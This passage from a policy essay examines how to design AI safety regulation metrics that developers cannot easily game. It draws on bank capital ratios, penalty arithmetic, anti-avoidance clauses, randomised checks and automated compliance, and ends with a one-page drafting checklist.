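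Anyone at any covered company can look for a way around a fixed number, and once one of them finds it, the others can copy it until the legislature amends the number. Under the bill's standard, a developer would have to get the same trick past an assessor at least every six months, and the assessor could ask for records, question staff and change its methods. That is a considerable advantage if the assessor is free to displease the developer. Otherwise, the developer may get an expert's signed statement that its precautions are adequate, which is more valuable than a good ratio.

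## Combining metrics, setting penalties and revising the rule

Two checks can be harder to game than one, but only if the easiest way to game the first does not also improve the result of the second. For example, a developer that has found a lenient assessor may still have a poor test score, and one that has inflated its spending ratio may still face a strict assessor. If the same trick improves both results, the second check adds paperwork but little protection against gaming.

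A drafter can test a proposed pair of metrics by finding the easiest way to game the first and working out how that would affect the second.

| First metric | Cheapest gaming route | Second metric | Effect on the second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of spending | Relabel product training as safety | Safety share of compute, using the same categories | Improves too |
| Safety share of spending | Relabel product training as safety | Serious faults that outsiders find in a fixed number of hours | None |
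| Training compute, estimated from the model's design | Leave out a training stage | Training compute, estimated from chip records | None, so a gap opens between the two |
| Pretraining loss, with a limit on how low it may go | Spoil the loss figure | Capability score after all training | None |

The first pair of metrics would double the reporting without catching any developer who games them. To game any of the other pairs, a developer would have to find a second trick and spend resources on it too.

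### Why banks have two capital ratios

Banking offers the best evidence on paired metrics, though only as an analogy. A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum for it in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total exposures

risk-based ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

The risk-based ratio weights each loan or security by risk, so a risky loan requires more capital than a safe one, while the leverage ratio weights them all equally.

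American regulators started in 1981 with a simple leverage rule, which required as much capital for safe assets as for risky ones. By 1987 Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chair, was complaining that it encouraged some banks to cut back on safe assets, which earned less. The Basel accords, a set of international standards, then introduced risk weights, and the second accord let large banks estimate the risks with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval.

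Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined what German banks did with this freedom from 2007. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks lending to the same company could both estimate its chance of default in the same year, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank needed. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for these loans.

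The banks seem to have known that the risk was higher than they reported, since they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. The understatement was largest at banks that were short of capital. The worst estimates were for loans made after the reform, so banks were not simply lowering the risk estimates on existing loans when the rules changed. The new incentive seems to have made the models less accurate, which Behn and colleagues compare to Goodhart's law.

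After the financial crisis, regulators brought the leverage ratio back alongside the risk-based one. The BIS's *Leverage ratio*, a chapter of the current Basel standards, calls it a simple "backstop", meaning a cruder metric that limits how far banks can game the risk-based ratio. In an invented example, a bank has €40 million of capital, €1,000 million of loans and, on honest estimates, €500 million of risk-weighted assets. Its risk-based ratio is 8 per cent, the minimum in this example. If its models understate the risk by a fifth, it can expand its lending to €1,250 million and still report 8 per cent. Its leverage ratio falls from 4 to 3.2 per cent, because that ratio does not depend on the models. The backstop works only if its minimum is high enough. A minimum of 3.5 per cent would stop the expansion at about €1,143 million, but a minimum of 3 per cent would not affect it.

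Banks game the leverage ratio in the opposite direction, by buying riskier assets. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) compared the 15 American banks subject to a new leverage rule with the next 18 largest. After regulators finalized the details in 2014, the covered banks bought riskier securities, and the average yield on their holdings rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. Overall bank risk did not rise, apparently because the banks closest to the limit also raised their leverage ratios. Choi and colleagues call the rule only partly effective because it limited borrowing but doesn't seem to have made the banks safer.

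Understating risk doesn't improve the leverage ratio, and buying risky assets worsens the risk-based ratio if the bank reports their risk accurately. A bank can still get around both ratios by buying risky assets and understating their risk, so even a well-chosen pair of metrics needs someone to check the estimates. As a check, the latest Basel rules add an "output floor", which stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the regulator's standard tables.

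### Safety buffers for AI models

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes similar buffers for the AI models that developers use internally. A riskier model would need stronger precautions, such as isolation from networks, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits. Three metrics would determine how strong. The first, effective compute-at-risk, is

ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning how many users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. The second metric counts expert hours spent attacking the model, weighted by the testers' independence and access. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

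The access weights are a good idea because they give developers a reason to give outside testers fuller access. An outsider's 500 hours would count as 500 with full access to the model but only 100 through the public interface. The weights are placeholders, though. A developer could also add hours by testing the same thing repeatedly, unless the regulator discounted the repeats, as Mehta recommends.

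ECAR is easier to game because it multiplies two judgements. If an honest assessor would put a model's autonomy at 0.8 and its reach at 0.6, a developer that reports 0.5 and 0.3 cuts the score by more than two thirds, although neither figure is absurd. The score also falls when a rival releases a more autonomous system, even though the developer's own model is no safer.

Mehta expects such gaming and borrows three remedies from banking: standard tables for A and R that act as a floor, publication of both the developer's own score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. The three metrics also limit one another to some extent, since understating a model's autonomy doesn't add testing hours. But the scheme has no close equivalent to the leverage ratio, because ECAR and the testing score both depend on judgement and testing hours are easy to buy. The paper does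 propose a small minimum for R, so that a capable model in a sealed environment doesn't score almost zero. A regulator could raise that minimum and add one for A, which would make training compute the backstop, though very efficient models would still score too low.

The paper also sets out the limits of the banking analogy. Capability has no balance sheet to audit, investors don't constantly reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can rescue everyone afterwards. Mehta concedes that the ratios could give false assurance, and proposes pilot exercises to test them. Until someone has run those exercises, the metrics are better suited to reporting than to deciding what a developer may do.

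### A penalty larger than the saving

However good the metrics are, a developer will be tempted to game them if it expects to gain. Let S be what it saves through cosmetic compliance, p the chance that the regulator detects this, and F the fine. Gaming doesn't pay if

p × F > S

In the illustrative points scheme, where relabelled work could earn 80 of the 100 points a developer needed, gaming saved $72 million a year. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the fine must exceed $72 million / 0.2, or $360 million, to deter this. The threshold is the same for a developer that games the rule every year, because at a 20 per cent annual chance of detection it is caught after five years on average, having saved $360 million. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the fine must exceed $720 million.

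California's maximum is far lower. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that a large developer that breaks SB 53, for example by not following its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even if detection were certain, that would not deter a developer that stood to save $72 million, unless the state could prove more than 72 separate violations. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, would have tied penalties to the cost of training compute, at up to 10 per cent for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. On a $140 million training run, the maximums would be $14 million and then $42 million.

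The EU can impose much larger fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table assumes that a euro is worth a dollar and that the Commission imposes the maximum fine.

| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection at which the fine cancels a $72 million saving |
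|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 million | Too small even if detection is certain |
| €2 billion | €60 million | Too small even if detection is certain |
| €12 billion | €360 million | 20% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | 6% |

A small company would usually save less by gaming, so a small fine may be enough to deter it. A laboratory that spends billions on research and has no sales is an exception. A legislature could cover such laboratories by basing the maximum fine on turnover or AI spending, whichever is larger. Actual fines may also be well below the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

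Raising the chance of detection from 20 to 40 per cent halves the necessary fine, and is probably easier than persuading a court to uphold a very large one. But the chance of detection varies greatly with the offence. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, including to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Outsiders can easily notice a missing summary, but would struggle to tell an inflated safety budget from an honest one. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

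Regulators have so few inspectors that they rely heavily on insiders to report violations. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with model providers, including contractors (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). California's legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections during drafting. This was probably a mistake, because contractors may run the tests whose results a developer wants to improve.

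The penalty for a false report should also be much larger than the penalty for an honest shortfall. Suppose a developer that admits to missing its target pays $50 million. If a false report has a 20 per cent chance of detection, lying is cheaper on average unless the penalty for it exceeds $250 million. SB 53 and Article 101 each set the same maximum for both offences, so any difference in practice depends on how the authorities use their discretion.

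Other sanctions can cost more than fines. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt more than a one-off fine. If a month's delay costs a developer $200 million (an invented figure), a two-month stop costs $400 million, which is more than the $360 million fine.

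A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on, and developers will know this. Delaying the developer's next release is a more believable threat because nobody depends on that model yet. For smaller failures, the regulator could order corrections, inspect more often at the developer's expense, or publish what it found. The regulator has to use whatever sanctions it has. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

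### Anti-avoidance clauses

A regulator cannot penalize a developer that has found a legal way around the rule. An anti-avoidance clause addresses this by letting the regulator disregard steps taken mainly to avoid the rule.

American law on cash deposits is an example from another field. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report. Federal law makes that a crime, even if the money is legal. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop took that week commits no offence. The two cases differ only in purpose, and their bank records can look identical.

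A ban on splitting deposits to stay under the limit closes a loophole that changing the limit could not, because people could split deposits to get under $5,000 too. The ban also makes the law less predictable. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses whose deposits merely looked suspicious, and in 2014 it said it would generally stop doing so where the money came from a legal source.

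For AI, a clause might read: "If a step has no substantial purpose except to change a reported figure or avoid a threshold, the regulator may calculate the figure as though the developer had not taken that step." Two affiliates that each train half of one model would then count as one developer. The clause should not apply to a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold, because that model really used less compute.

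Managers' private motives are hard to prove, so the regulator should ask whether the step would have made commercial sense without the rule. Developers also need a way to find out whether the clause applies to their plans. They could request a ruling in advance, with a deadline for the answer, and the regulator could publish each decision without the company's name. When the regulator first applies the clause to a new kind of scheme, it could recalculate the metric without imposing a fine, and reserve fines for developers that repeat the scheme or hide it. This gives up some deterrence, but a numerical metric is much less appealing if honest companies can't rely on it.

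### Keeping part of the test secret

A regulator can also make gaming harder by not revealing exactly what it will measure. Jeremy Bentham suggested this for civil service examinations in 1830, reasoning that candidates who couldn't predict the questions would have to study everything.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it helps an employer not to reveal exactly how pay will be calculated. An employee has two tasks, one of which she finds easier, and only she knows which. Her employer wants a balance. If the employer announces how much each task will count, she concentrates too heavily on the easier one. Suppose the employer instead publishes two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random after she has done the work. If she dislikes risk, she protects herself by working on both.

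She dislikes the uncertainty, so the employer has to pay her more. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employee has no private knowledge to exploit, if her dislike of risk is too weak to make her do both tasks, or if the employer puts too little value on balance between the tasks. Secrecy works best when she only slightly prefers one task, or when she strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure her work accurately.

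The condition about risk matters most for AI developers. A company with a $10 billion budget may treat a possible $5 million fine as a normal cost and prepare for only half the tests. It is less likely to take that risk if failing any test would delay a release.

A regulator can make its checks unpredictable and still let developers find out what the law requires before judging them by it. The need for such notice is a strong argument against secret obligations and secret pass marks, but not against unpredictable checks. A regulator could publish 20 areas that it may test and the standard for each, then draw five at random for each model. The developer would know everything it must do, just as a taxpayer knows the tax rules without knowing whether an audit is coming. An outside body could make the draw to prevent favouritism. The developer should see the questions and results afterwards and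 be able to appeal. Secrets also leak, often to companies that hire former officials, so a fresh draw is safer than a fixed hidden list.

### Keeping the rule up to date

Even a metric that is hard to game will need revision. A purpose clause helps by stating what the metric stands for, so that officials and courts don't treat the number as the goal. It might read: "The compute threshold is a proxy for dangerous capability, and a model below it is not necessarily safe." Such clauses take almost no effort to include. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds little evidence either way on whether they work, though several important court decisions have relied on them.

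Scheduled reviews have a worse record. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, American agencies often treat them as a formality, although reviews often work well in other countries. One likely reason is that an agency gains little by finding fault with its own rule. Another is that nobody collected the data needed to judge the rule, and nothing happens if the review finds no problem. A better design would give the review to a different body, fix its questions in the statute and require data collection from the first day.

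Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered and whether developers could tell before they start training that they would be. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass an amendment to adopt them.

A legislature can act faster by delegating limited updates to an agency, which might be allowed to move a threshold up or down by a factor of ten but not to change the obligation or the penalties. American agencies normally have to invite public comments and then wait 30 days before a rule takes effect, but they can sometimes issue an "interim final rule" at once and take comments later. The 2023 revision of the chip-export rules took effect in less than a week that way. The agency could also publish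 its method for updates in advance. Issues in Science and Technology describes a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, in which companies tell the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand what they may change and how they will validate each change.

An expiry date means that whoever wants to keep a metric has to justify renewing it. The American limits on computer exports had no such date and stayed in force until 2006, years after they had stopped working. Issues in Science and Technology recommends an expiry date for every major evaluation framework. However, developers who dislike a rule could then end it by blocking its renewal. A drafter can prevent this by letting the metric expire while the obligation continues. If nobody renews the metric, developers face a fallback they like less, such as a full assessment by outside experts, which gives them a reason to help produce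 a better metric.

Some problems shouldn't wait for a scheduled review. A statute can list signals that start one within, say, 90 days:

- Reported figures bunch just on the favourable side of a line.
- The metric rises for two years while independent measures stay flat, for example if safety spending grows by half and outside testers still find as many serious faults.
- A developer gives the regulator one figure and uses another for its own decisions, as the German banks seem to have done when they set interest rates. An AI developer might describe a model as narrow in its filings and as able to run a whole department in its sales material.
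- Nearly every developer reaches the maximum score.
- Serious incidents come from developers or models that the rule doesn't cover.

Each signal can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic change. For instance, a flat fault count may mean testers have become better at finding faults.

### When AI does the compliance work

AI may soon change the costs used in all these calculations. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the work that regulation requires, including safety tests, monitoring and reports. They suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. In their sample text, a law restricting the export of models that could help an untrained person make a pathogen would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found a suitable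 automated test. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and have false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1 per cent.

Even with that error rate, most of the models the test flags could be harmless. If 5 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the test would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 10. O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge that models could gain the dangerous ability before the test is ready, and that someone could use the test's results to train a more dangerous model.

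AI lowers the cost of cosmetic compliance too. Suppose that in the points scheme AI cuts the cost of a point from $1 million to $0.5 million for real safety work, and from $0.1 million to $0.01 million for relabelling. Gaming 80 points then saves about $39 million instead of $72 million, so a smaller fine would deter it. But an AI system that writes plausible justifications could also relabel much more of the company's work as safety work. If it relabelled enough to earn all 100 points, the developer could comply for $1 million and do no real safety work.

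O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a company using an approved compliance system could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume it had complied. They would deny this protection to companies that mislead or manipulate the system. But someone has to catch those companies, and a developer of advanced AI is unusually well placed to learn what such a system will accept. A safer version would let the regulator run its own system on the original records and recheck a random sample by hand. This would lower the regulator's costs as well as the developer's, so the regulator could check far more of what developers report.

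### A one-page specification

A drafter who can't fill in one of these entries has probably found the part of the rule that developers will exploit first.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Obligation | The harm to reduce, in one sentence that doesn't mention the metric |
| Trigger | Who is covered, on what date, counting which affiliates; "either" or "both" if there are two tests |
| Metric | The formula, unit and period, with numerator and denominator reported separately |
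| What counts | A list of included and excluded activities, with the same labels in every filing |
| Cheapest way to comply | Each route, its cost and its limit; how much of the obligation the cheapest mix delivers |
| Backstop | A second metric that the cheapest gaming route doesn't improve, and the level at which it starts to matter |
| Checking | Which records, who inspects them, and who chooses and pays the inspector |
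| Random element | The published list of possible checks, who makes the draw, and when the developer sees the results |
| Minimum fine | The saving from gaming, divided by the chance of detection |
| Other sanctions | Orders the regulator can give, and the extra penalty for a false report |
| Anti-avoidance | Which steps the regulator may disregard, and the deadline for an advance ruling |
| Signals for review | The figures that start a review, the independent data to compare, and who conducts it |
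| Updates | Who may change the metric, by how much and how fast |
| Expiry | The date on which the metric lapses, and what applies if nobody renews it |
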